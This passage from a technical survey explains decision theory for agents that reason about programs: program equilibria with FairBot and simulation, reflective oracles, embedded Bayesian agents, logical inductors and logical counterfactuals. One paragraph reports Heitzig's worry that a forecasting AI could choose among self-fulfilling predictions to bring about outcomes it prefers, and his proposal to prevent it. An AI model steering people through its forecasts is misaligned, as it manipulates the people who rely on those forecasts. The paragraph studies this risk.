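Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, in which programs that earned more became more common, to see whether programs such as FairBot would come to dominate. When they assumed that the disputed proofs of failure do not fit within the limit, all 1,000 runs ended in full cooperation with FairBot still present. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of 1,000 runs reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still at mutual defection when the simulation stopped. The results depend on which programs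 are in the population, but FairBot's success in these simulations does not seem to depend on whether the disputed proofs fit within the limit.

### Simulating the opponent and stopping at random

A program can also avoid proofs altogether and go back to running its opponent, if it has some way to end the regress. Howard's fixed limit on simulation steps ended it, but led two copies to defect. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, which he introduced in 2019, stops at random and cooperates when it does. As Oesterheld sets it out, the program works like this:

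- With probability ε, return C.
- Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its input, and return whatever it returns.

Suppose two of these programs meet and both use ε = 0.05. The first cooperates at once with probability 0.05. Otherwise, it runs the second, which also cooperates at once with probability 0.05 or else runs the first again, and so on. The chain continues past n program runs with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6 percent for n = 100. This probability approaches zero as n increases, so the chain ends with probability 1. The chain takes 1/ε = 20 runs on average, counting the first. The other player's program starts its own chain, so a whole game takes 40 runs on average.

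The last run returns C. The run that called it copies that move, and so does each earlier run, back to the first. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even though each relies on chance. Random stopping succeeds where Howard's fixed limit failed because each run in the chain is in the same position as the first, with the same chance of stopping.

However, the program cooperates with probability ε even against a program that always defects. It gets 0 when it cooperates and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − ε. With the twin dilemma's payoffs and ε = 0.05, it averages 0.95, compared with 1 for FairBot, and the defector averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10. Reducing ε to 0.01 cuts the average loss to 0.01 but raises the average chain length to 100 runs.

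Two such programs form a program equilibrium as long as ε is not too large. Suppose one player switches to a program that cooperates with probability q. The remaining ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The player who switched gets 2 if the other program cooperates, plus 1 if their own defects, for an average of

2(ε + (1 − ε)q) + (1 − q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If ε is at most 1/2, no value of q gives the player more than the 2 they get by not switching. Oesterheld's limit is 2/3 because he uses slightly different payoffs.

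### Pairing simulation with proof

Oesterheld showed in 2022 that programs that simulate can cooperate with programs that search for proofs. One example is the ε-grounded program playing against FairBot. From FairBot's code, PA proves that if the ε-grounded program provably cooperates, FairBot cooperates. From the ε-grounded program's code, PA proves that if FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, because it returns C both when it stops at once and when it copies FairBot. PA therefore proves that if the ε-grounded program provably cooperates, then it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it does cooperate, so FairBot finds the proof and both cooperate. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because the conditional it searches for follows directly from the ε-grounded program's code.

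The ε-grounded program cooperates with DefectBot a fraction ε of the time, so Oesterheld changed PrudentBot's test to require that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. With ε = 0.05, the two programs cooperate if θ is at most 0.95. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded program cooperates only 5 percent of the time.

Oesterheld's proofs concern agents that can search without limit, but the simulating program should be an easier opponent than FairBot for a bounded PrudentBot. The program runs DefectBot instead of searching for a proof about it, so PrudentBot doesn't have to prove that a search failed. He notes that plain PA is then strong enough for PrudentBot's DefectBot test.

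### What simulation can achieve

Another advantage of simulation, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, is that a program can run an opponent it doesn't understand. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do, but a program can still run the network and observe its output.

The ε-grounded method fails with more than two players. If a program simulates both of its opponents, each simulated program starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new simulations. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the tenth generation contains more than 600 simulations on average, and the process may never end. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but Cooper and colleagues give a three-player game in which this doesn't work.

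In this game, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3 units, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave them alone or move 3 units from one of them to the other. If both cooperate and player 1 leaves them alone, each player gets 6. Defecting is unprofitable for player 2 only if player 3 also defects and player 1 takes 3 units from player 2, who then ends up with 5. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whether to punish player 2 or player 3, because player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3 for a defection in a simulation further down the chain.

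Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the sequence without its first number, without its first two, and so on until all the counted numbers have been removed. Every simulated program therefore has fewer numbers to count, so the process ends. The program treats the resulting moves as the history of a repeated game, so it can identify which program defected first. The simulated programs can't detect that they are being simulated, just as players in a repeated game that might end after any round don't know which round is the last.

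With shared random numbers, these programs can support any payoffs that the players could achieve together and that give each player strictly more than the others could hold that player to. Tennenholtz proved a similar result for programs that compare their texts, but those programs are sensitive to differences in how the code is written. Cooper and colleagues proved that if each program has only its own random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot match Tennenholtz's result in full, though they can still support cooperation in the three-player game. Which outcomes they can support in general is an open question.

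### When an agent can simulate its predictor

FairBot needs a high enough proof-length limit to find its proof, and raising the limit further does no harm. But extra computing power can harm an agent that chooses by comparing the consequences of its actions, as it did for Dai's two players when the later mover had the faster computer. In 2010 Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", that isolates this difficulty.

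Here the predictor has less computing power than the agent and doesn't simulate it in detail. She relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. To make this concrete, suppose she searches for a proof of at most N symbols that the agent will take only the opaque box, and puts in the million if she finds one. The agent is Slepnev's proof searcher, with a limit so much higher than N that it can write out the predictor's whole search. Leaving aside spurious proofs, it reasons as follows:

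1. Following the predictor's search to the end establishes what is in the opaque box. Call this amount b.
2. Taking one box therefore yields b, and taking both yields b + 1,000.
3. So it is better to take both.

The agent reaches line 3 whatever b is. A sound predictor can't have proved that this agent takes one box, so she has left the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

A weaker agent does better if its entire run is short enough to write out in N symbols. It can prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will find the proof consisting of that run, and the payoff will be a million. Because it cannot follow the predictor's search, it never reaches line 1, so it takes one box and gets the million.

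The extra power causes the problem in line 1. Until the agent has worked out b, it can connect its action to its payoff only through what the predictor can prove about it, and that connection makes the contents of the box depend on its choice. Once S proves that the box is empty, S also proves "if the agent takes one box, the box is empty" and "if the agent takes both, the box is empty", because anything S proves outright follows from every premise. The predictor is still responding to facts about the agent's program, but ordinary implication no longer shows this, just as the calculators' displays stopped being correlated for the engineer once she had done the multiplication. The chicken rule doesn't help, because it only stops S from proving what the agent will do, and the problem here comes from what S proves about the predictor.

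FairBot is in a similar position but still cooperates. By the time it does, it has proved that its opponent will too, so a causal theorist would say it should defect. Critch replies that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so two FairBots could not have done better. Similarly, no agent facing the predictor can take both boxes and find the million. But FairBot cooperates because its designers programmed it to do so when it finds such a proof, and an agent that compares payoffs has no such instruction.

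The simplest response is to give the agent a lower limit. This would work against one particular predictor, but the agent needs its computing power for other problems, and perhaps nobody knows in advance which predictor it will face. A better agent would recognise for itself when to stop. It might be able to prove that acting on any proof longer than N leaves it with only $1,000. Slepnev's agent could prove this but couldn't use the result, because its rule is to act on the best theorem it has found, however long the proof. Finding a proof longer than N does no harm in itself, but the agent would have to be able to ignore it afterwards.

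One suggestion along these lines is to let a proof use its own length as a premise. The payoff in the proof's conclusion could then depend on the proof's length, and the agent would prefer a short proof that leads to $1,000,000 over a long one that leads to $1,000. This describes the behaviour we want, but nobody offered a proof that such an agent would work.

Another response extends Dai's updateless approach from observations to calculations. Before running the simulation, the agent would decide what to do for each possible result. The policy "take one box whatever the simulation shows" is simple enough for the predictor to prove things about, and it earns a million.

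It is hard for the agent to decide how early to choose a policy. If it commits after very little thought, it may not yet understand the problem, but if it waits too long, it will already know what the predictor did. To compare policies at the right moment, it has to estimate how likely each result of the calculation is before finishing it, and an agent that relies only on proofs cannot do this.

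## Agents that predict themselves with probabilities

An agent can assign a probability to the result of a calculation it has not finished. Probabilities also give two agents that predict each other a way to avoid the regress in which each models the other modelling it. We look for a set of predictions, one for each agent, that are all correct when every agent holds its own. This works only if such a set exists.

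In Matching Pennies, the players' predictions can't both be correct unless they can be probabilities. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, the first plays the move it predicts and the second plays the other one, so no pair of moves fits both rules. Binmore concluded that a machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game. If each player instead plays heads half the time and expects the other to do the same, both predictions are correct and neither player can gain by changing.

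Game theorists have long used such mixed strategies. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) objected that classical game theory treats players as special objects that are explicitly listed. They wanted each player to be an ordinary part of a world that is itself a program, and still be able to predict that world, including the other players.

### An oracle for programs that consult it

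The oracles in earlier sections were idealised devices that could determine whether a proof exists or a program halts. A halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult it, so it doesn't help here. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle.

Each question consists of a program M and a number p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and consult the oracle, but it must return 0 or 1 with probability 1. The question is whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The rules for answering are:

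- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule prevents a contradiction. Consider a contrary program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

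- If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes. Then x would be 1 and 1 − x would be 0.
- If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer no. Then x would be 0 and 1 − x would be 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so 1 − x is exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability. These probabilities depend on the number in the program's query. If that number is 0.9 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning shows that the oracle answers yes 10 percent of the time and the program returns 1 the other 90 percent.

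### Why such an oracle exists

For the contrary program, we can find x with a graph. For each guess at x, we work out how often the program would return 1 and plot the value of x that the rules would then require. If the guess is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, so the required value is 1; if it is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, so the required value is 0. Neither value matches the guess. At 1/2 the rules allow any odds, so a vertical line joins the two parts of the graph. This line crosses the diagonal, where the guess equals the required value, at x = 1/2.

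Fallenstein and colleagues use the same idea for all questions and all programs at once. They start with a list that gives the odds of a yes for every possible question and a probability of returning 1 for every program. From this list they work out which lists may come next:

1. For each question, compare the program's listed probability with p. This fixes the new odds of a yes, or leaves them free if the two numbers are equal.
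2. For each program, carry out one step. If it halts, its new probability is 1 or 0, according to what it returned. Otherwise, use the listed probability for the state it has reached.
3. If that step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, average the listed probabilities for the two possible states.

The programs can refer to one another without causing a problem, because none of them has to be run to the end. An extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list is among its own successors, and the odds on that list define a reflective oracle. The theorem requires that any average of two permitted successors also be permitted, and this condition would fail if the oracle could answer only yes or no in cases of equality.

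### Players who consult the oracle

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs to ask only one question. Scale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities it would get from the two actions. The agent refers the oracle to a short program E, which runs the world once with each action and then returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

If the world is random, E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks whether that probability is greater than 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The world can contain other agents of this kind without causing a regress, because each asks only one question and then acts.

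Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's random answers make each player choose heads half the time.

In the twin dilemma, the agents defect. Suppose action 1 is defecting and the payoffs are divided by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1. E changes this copy's move but not the other copy's program, so the payoff from defecting is always 1/3 higher. E therefore returns 1 with probability 2/3, the oracle answers yes, and both copies defect. Fallenstein and colleagues built their agents to follow causal decision theory, and removing the regress does not change what that theory recommends.

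### What the oracle costs

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. Another program could go through the first program's possible coin tosses, calculate which answer it is more likely to give, and return the value that makes that answer wrong. This method fails against a true reflective oracle because programs can only sample its answers, not calculate their odds from its code.

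Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable. This means a program can repeatedly revise its guess for the odds of each answer and converge on the correct value, although we may never know how close the current guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes limit-computable strategies that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are playing.

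A small part of an oracle can be easier to obtain than the whole. Suppose we have a finite set of questions about programs, and each program consults the oracle only a limited number of times and only on questions in the set. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn these questions into a game whose Nash equilibria give the answers, so any method of finding equilibria can be used to answer them.

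### Several consistent predictions

Unlike the contrary program, a program that agrees with the oracle can have more than one consistent probability of returning 1. Suppose the program asks the oracle whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, and returns 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Its probability of returning 1 is then x, the probability that the oracle answers yes. This can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the rules for reflective oracles don't determine which.

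The choice between consistent oracles can affect payoffs. In Dai's game with two numbered copies, each gets $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B, and nothing otherwise. Some reflective oracles make copy 1 choose A and copy 2 choose B, others do the reverse, and both kinds give each copy $10. Under a third kind, each copy chooses A or B with equal probability and gets $5 on average. If the copies had no numbers and asked the oracle the same question, only the random outcome would be consistent.

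Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, takes up this problem for a different sort of oracle, an AI system whose forecasts influence the events they predict. Suppose a founder asks such a system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, so either 0.1 or 0.9 would prove accurate if the system forecast it. Her question doesn't determine which number to give, so a system that has to pick one is deciding something about her future. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use this freedom to bring about outcomes it prefers.

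He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead of a single number. It isn't enough to require that the event's actual probability, once the set is announced, belong to the set. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass that test, so the system would still have to choose between them, and the uninformative set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always passes. Heitzig's stronger condition takes into account that readers may narrow the set down and act on part of it. The set C must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers adopting some part of C:

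C = { f(C′) : C′ is part of C }

Here f(C′) is the probability of the event if the system answered C′. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the system reports it.

Suppose the startup's chance would be 0.3 if the system gave no answer, and that announcing 0.3, 0.1 or both would lower it to 0.1. We start with the empty set, which stands for no answer. This gives 0.3, so we add 0.3 to the set. Announcing 0.3 gives 0.1, so we add 0.1. No subset of {0.1, 0.3} leads to any other value, so the system reports that set. The set omits 0.9, although a forecast of 0.9 would also come true. Heitzig acknowledges this and offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value.

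The method also works for a program that reads a forecast of its move and does the opposite. The smallest consistent set contains 0 and 1, which is correct, but we learn from it only that the program might make either move.

This proposal doesn't give an agent a complete decision method. The agent would still need a rule for acting on a set of probabilities, and the best action may differ from one probability in the set to another. Heitzig also takes the function f as given. But f describes what would happen after answers the forecaster will not give, so it relies on the same kind of supposition as a logical counterfactual.

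### Treating one's own actions as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of agents that predict themselves. A standard Bayesian agent assigns weights to possible environments, which don't include its own behaviour, and revises the weights as it observes what happens. The paper's "embedded Bayesian agent" assigns weights to possible universes instead. Each universe gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for what it observes, so the agent also revises its weights when it acts.

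To evaluate an action, the agent calculates what it would expect to observe if it learned that it had taken that action. Suppose it gives most of the weight to universes in which its opponent runs the same policy. Learning that it had cooperated would then shift weight towards universes in which both cooperate. Within any single universe, the players' simultaneous moves do not influence each other. The moves are correlated only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in, much as the calculators' displays were correlated only for an engineer who did not know the product.

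This approach measures similarity by how much the agent's policy and its environment reveal about each other. Let w(π, ν) be the weight the agent gives to a universe with policy π and environment ν, where the environment includes the other agents. Let w(π) and w(ν) be the total weights of all universes with that policy and with that environment. The degree of similarity is

log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν)) ]

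For example, suppose the agent thinks that each player either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability. If it is certain that the other player has the same policy, each of the two possible universes has weight 1/2, and the degree of similarity is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. If it thinks the policies are independent, each of the four possible universes has weight 1/4, and the degree of similarity is zero.

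This definition avoids the question of when two physical systems run the same algorithm, because it measures the agent's beliefs rather than the programs. Two agents with identical code can therefore have a similarity of zero if they start with the wrong beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues note that the measure could also be high for policies and environments that have nothing in common, if the agent's initial weights linked them.

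They do have an argument for starting with suitable beliefs. A common weighting method, due to Ray Solomonoff, favours universes that a shorter program can describe. A universe with two copies of one agent needs a description only about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. Meulemans and colleagues proved that Solomonoff's weights always link policies to environments to some extent, and that for some pairs the degree of similarity is as high as we like. But this does not establish how much weight an agent will give to the hypothesis that a particular opponent is its copy.

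### A list that includes the truth

For the agent's predictions to become accurate, the true universe should be on its list with a weight above zero. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied learning in repeated games in 1993, called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when agents are learning about one another. If agent 1's best policy is missing from agent 2's list, adding it changes agent 2's predictions and may change agent 2's best policy, which might then be missing from agent 1's list. Adding that policy can change agent 1's best policy again. The result is another infinite regress, in the form of an endless series of additions to the lists.

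Reflective oracles end the series. The list includes every universe that a program with access to the oracle can generate. An agent that plans with the oracle's help is such a program, so the list already includes universes containing it and others like it. Leike and colleagues used this method for standard Bayesian agents, and Meulemans and colleagues extended it to embedded agents.

Meulemans and colleagues also devised an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This oracle answers questions about the agent's own overall prediction, which is the weighted average of the predictions of all the universes on its list. Unlike reflective oracles, it doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt. But all the agents that use it must start with the same weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though this limit can grow over time.

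With either device, all the agents have to use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "precomputed consistency" among the agents and would like to avoid it. The agents are also uncomputable. Any practical version would probably not have the true universe on its list, and nobody knows how quickly the results would then degrade.

### New kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player assumes that the others would keep their policies even if it changed its own. An embedded agent might not assume this, so Meulemans and colleagues define two other kinds of equilibrium.

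In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens. The agents may disagree about what would follow from actions that none of them takes. In an embedded equilibrium, they all use the same account of what would follow. This account, a set of permitted universes with a probability for each, comes from outside the agents, for instance from a designer who requires all players to run the same code.

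Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, since the common account can be one in which the other players' policies stay fixed. Mutual cooperation in the twin dilemma is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Embedded equilibrium also differs from correlated equilibrium, in which players act on private signals from a common source. There, a player who ignores its signal still assumes that the others will follow theirs.

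The main theorems concern repeated games in which all players see every move and know their own payoffs:

| What Meulemans and colleagues prove | What they assume |
|---|---|
| An agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities | The true universe is on its list |
| Play comes as close as we like to a subjective embedded equilibrium | As above for every agent, and each gives every possible action some probability |
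| Play comes as close as we like to an embedded equilibrium | As above, and all agents make the same overall predictions |

None of these theorems guarantees that the agents will cooperate, because mutual defection can also be an equilibrium of each kind.

The guarantees are much weaker when agents can't observe everything and have to learn what rewards their actions bring. An agent might believe that any departure from its current policy would be a catastrophe, so it never departs and never finds out otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues proved that in this setting any set of deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs.

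### Twins that don't know they are twins

Meulemans and colleagues work through an example in which two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as in the twin dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from a list of possible policies. Both agents start with the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move, though neither knows this in advance.

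Let c be the probability that an agent currently gives to the other being its copy, and let r be the probability that an independently drawn policy would cooperate in this round. Then

- cooperating is worth 2(c + (1 − c)r)
- defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − c)r

Cooperating is better when c is greater than 1/2. If α is below 1/2, the agents begin by defecting. Each round of mutual defection is evidence that they are copies, because independently drawn policies would sometimes have differed. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the list would have defected in every round so far. By Bayes' rule, c is greater than 1/2 when

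α > m/(1 + m)

As more rounds pass, m falls, but never below the probability that a policy drawn from the list defects for ever against a defector. Suppose this minimum is 0.05, and the amount by which m exceeds it halves each round. With α = 0.1, the agents cooperate once m is below 1/9. After successive rounds, m is 0.525, 0.288, 0.169 and 0.109, so they defect four times and then cooperate for ever. With α = 0.04, m would have to fall below about 0.042, which is less than its minimum, so the agents defect for ever, even though they are exact copies and have always made the same move.

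Whether the twins cooperate therefore depends on what they believed before they met. Meulemans and colleagues use the argument about shorter descriptions to support a large α.

### Actions with probability zero

Once the agents in this example settle on cooperating, they become almost certain that they will cooperate. If they were completely certain, defecting would have probability zero, and they could no longer calculate what to expect from it.

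At any finite time, the agents avoid this problem by giving every possible action a nonzero probability. Meulemans and colleagues call this a grain of uncertainty. One way to ensure it is to add to the list a universe where everything happens at random. The agent only has to be slightly unsure what it will do, and need not act at random.

When no uncertainty remains, they define the missing conditional probabilities using a sequence of beliefs that approach certainty. Suppose an agent gives probability 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting. For any ε above zero, the agent expects its opponent to defect if it defects itself. If we keep this expectation when ε reaches zero, cooperating is the best choice, since it yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

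A different series of beliefs leads to the opposite advice. If the agent gives probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to its defecting while its opponent cooperates, the series still approaches certainty that both cooperate as ε approaches 0, but the agent now expects to get 3 by defecting. Nothing the agents observe while they both cooperate favours one series over the other. The definition makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but whoever chooses the series has to supply the assumption that the players are linked.

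### Actions as evidence

Embedded agents treat their own actions as evidence about the world, so they follow a form of evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal decision theory is right for an agent that intervenes from outside the system it is modelling, but that an agent that is part of the system would make worse predictions if it ignored the evidence its own choices provide.

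Causal theorists such as Lewis can accept that a choice is evidence and still deny that this is a reason to make it, so more accurate predictions don't settle the dispute.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their approach captures some of the central ideas of functional decision theory without logical counterfactuals. The agent is uncertain which program it is running, and it considers universes in which that program cooperates and others in which it defects. It does this without supposing that a fixed program returns something other than its actual output. This works as long as the agent remains uncertain. Yudkowsky gave a similar defence of timeless decision theory.

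Behaviour alone can't show which kind of reasoning an agent uses. A standard Bayesian agent that has to learn how its world works can give some weight to an environment that copies its every move. Meulemans and colleagues show that two such agents also learn to cooperate if that weight is above the same threshold. Each falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's.

### Logical inductors

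Reflective oracles and embedded agents that rely on them are uncomputable, but a logical inductor is computable. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. The statements can be about the outputs of programs, including the inductor itself.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain the idea with a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor sets a price for each share every day, and a price of 50 cents means it gives the statement a 50 percent probability. Traders are programs that run in polynomial time, a standard definition of reasonably fast. The inductor is good if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For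 example, if the inductor kept pricing true statements of some easily recognised kind at 60 cents, a trader could keep buying shares in them and gain 40 cents on each.

*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a computable logical inductor exists. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices that the supertrader cannot exploit. Such prices exist because traders' orders must change continuously with the price, so there is always a price at which a trader neither buys nor sells. This condition rules out abrupt switches from buying to selling at a threshold price, the kind of jump that a reflective oracle handles by randomising.

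The similarity appears with the self-referential statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents", with a separate version for each day. If the price were 30 cents on many days, those statements would be true and a trader could profit by buying them. If it were 70 cents, they would be false and a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 50 cents. It may be slightly above or below that on any particular day, but no fast trader can profit indefinitely by guessing which.

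### Basing decisions on a logical inductor

Dai's theory lacked a measure of how one computation's output is related to another's, which logical inductors seem to supply. An agent could use the inductor's probabilities to estimate its payoff given each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. But the estimates are unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes.

Suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 every day. To estimate its chance of getting 10 if it takes the $10, it divides the price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets 10" by the price of "the agent takes the $10". The two prices should be equal. But if the agent has been taking the $5, the second price might be only 0.1 cents. A first price of zero would then be wrong by only 0.1 cents, yet the agent would conclude that it has no chance of getting 10 if it takes the $10.

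A trader who notices the error has little to gain from correcting it, because the underpriced share pays out only if the agent takes the $10. If the probability of that starts at 1/2 and halves every day, a trader who buys one share a day at a price of zero can expect to make at most $1 in total. A logical inductor only has to prevent unlimited profits, so the mistaken estimate can last for ever. The five-and-ten problem therefore arises again, this time without a misleading proof. The agent expects to get nothing from taking the $10, so it never takes it and never discovers its mistake.

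The usual remedy is forced exploration, which makes the agent try each action at random from time to time. If the agent explores on day n with probability 1/n, it still tries each action infinitely often, so traders can make unlimited profits from persistent errors, while the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. The loss on a particular day can still be serious. Meulemans and colleagues point out that random exploration can incapacitate an agent. They add that this is compatible with theorems that exploring agents eventually act optimally, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

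Exploration can also change what the agent learns. Suppose two copies play the twin dilemma every day, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing the opposite of what it decided. Once they have learned what they usually do, their estimates approach these values:

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both usually cooperate | 1.98 | 2.98 |
| Both usually defect | 0.02 | 1.02 |
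| Both always explore on the same days | 2 | 1 |

When the copies explore independently, a copy that usually cooperates defects only when it is exploring, and its twin is then almost certainly cooperating. Defecting therefore looks better by exactly 1, as in the causal calculation, and the copies learn to defect. Slepnev raised this difficulty about agents that sometimes act at random. In the last row, the same random numbers determine when both copies explore, so their moves always match and they learn to cooperate.

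A similar failure occurs in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee the agent's decision but not when the agent will explore. An agent that usually takes one box then gets an extra $1,000 whenever it randomly takes both. It learns to take both boxes, and the predictor then leaves the opaque box empty.

An agent could instead consult the inductor early, before the inductor has worked out what the agent and its twin will do. The prices may still link the two moves, and the agent could use them to choose a policy, as Dai's approach requires. But the guarantee that a logical inductor's prices can't be exploited applies to profits over unlimited time. It doesn't cover the quality of the prices on any particular day, and early prices can be almost arbitrary.

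## Accounts that avoid logically impossible premises

Proof search and logical induction are both attempts to work out what would follow if a program returned an output that it does not return. Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, argues in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that we should not expect a satisfactory theory of such suppositions. She imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A. It takes action X, though it feels free to take Y instead. Later it runs A on the observations it had then, and A returns X. If the robot still believes it could have taken Y, it has to believe in a possible world where A returns Y on those observations. But A's output is a mathematical fact, so that world contains a contradiction.

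### Can there be a theory of logical counterfactuals?

Taylor gives two reasons for doubt. Nobody has produced a good theory, and in a sense nobody could, because anyone who reasons far enough about a contradictory world will reach the contradiction. Every conclusion then follows by the principle of explosion.

The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals has a similar result, since it makes every counterfactual with an impossible premise true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, uses the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so presumably could not have been fish. On the standard account, it is true both that whales would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave exactly as they do now. An agent can't use such a theory to compare two moves.

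Taylor's first reason is a fair report of progress, but past failures don't show that a theory is impossible. Her second reason depends on ordinary logic applying inside the imagined world. In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction does not imply everything. One commenter on her post thought that such a logic could support something like pretending that 1 + 1 = 3, but added that we would need a separate reason to trust the results. Taylor's argument therefore doesn't refute this kind of theory, but it shows that the theory must specify which inferences to block.

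Another commenter asked whether the imagined world is incoherent from the agent's point of view or only from an omniscient one. An agent that is still deliberating can't learn its output by running its code to the end, because that run includes the deliberation, so it may never find the contradiction. But an agent can sometimes prove, without running its code, that it won't take some action, which is how spurious counterfactuals arise. And the robot that runs A afterwards, or an observer with a faster computer, finds the contradiction as soon as the run ends.

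The argument also assumes that the reasoner keeps believing the facts that the supposition contradicts. A third commenter gave the example of a broken vase and a wet floor, and asked whether the floor would have stayed dry if the vase had not broken. Adding "the vase is not broken" to everything we already know produces a contradiction. Pearl's method avoids this by first deleting the fact that the vase is broken, along with anything that implies it. To apply the method to the robot, we have to decide which facts to delete.

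### If the agent's code had been different

Taylor proposes deleting the fact that the robot's code is A. One program can't implement two different policies. If the robot's policy had been to take Y on seeing that its code was A, its code would have been some other program, B, and it would not have seen A. A world in which a robot runs B and does what B does is consistent. Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code. In her view, the robot wrongly assumed that what it sees depends only on its earlier actions, when the code it sees depends on its entire policy.

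Taylor does not apply this account to the twin dilemma. Suppose both machines run A, and A returns C. If one copy had defected, its code would have been B, but it is unclear which program the other machine would have been running. Taylor's reply to Demski suggests an approach. He asked whether the imagined code would conflict with how programmers wrote it. Taylor answered that an agent with code B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, so something earlier must have been different too. The changes extend back in time until they reach a starting point, such as different initial conditions or a different random event.

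If a programmer wrote one file and installed it on both machines, the obvious way for the agent to have run B instead of A is for the file to have been different. The twin would then run B as well, so defecting would yield 1, cooperating would yield 2, and the agent cooperates. But a random error in installing the file on this machine could also have made the agent run B. The twin would then still run A, and defecting would yield 3. Cooperation therefore follows from the machines' common history only if we add a judgement about which alternative history is most plausible.

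The account also seems to treat copies with no common origin as unconnected. Suppose two programmers happened to write the same program independently. Changing one program gives no reason to change the other, unless the change goes back to something that influenced both. If it doesn't, the agent would defect, whereas functional decision theory would have it cooperate because both machines compute the same function.

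A reader suggested making the smallest possible change by replacing A with a program A′ that differs only in returning Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea. This change specifies the agent's new code, but not whether the twin has it too.

Demski doubts that an agent should care about the consistent alternatives. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path, which always yields 10, and a right path, which yields 5. Its code makes it go left. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite a lifetime of evidence that left is better, and the most probable universe containing such code may be very different from ours. Perhaps going right usually yields 100 there, in which case the agent goes right.

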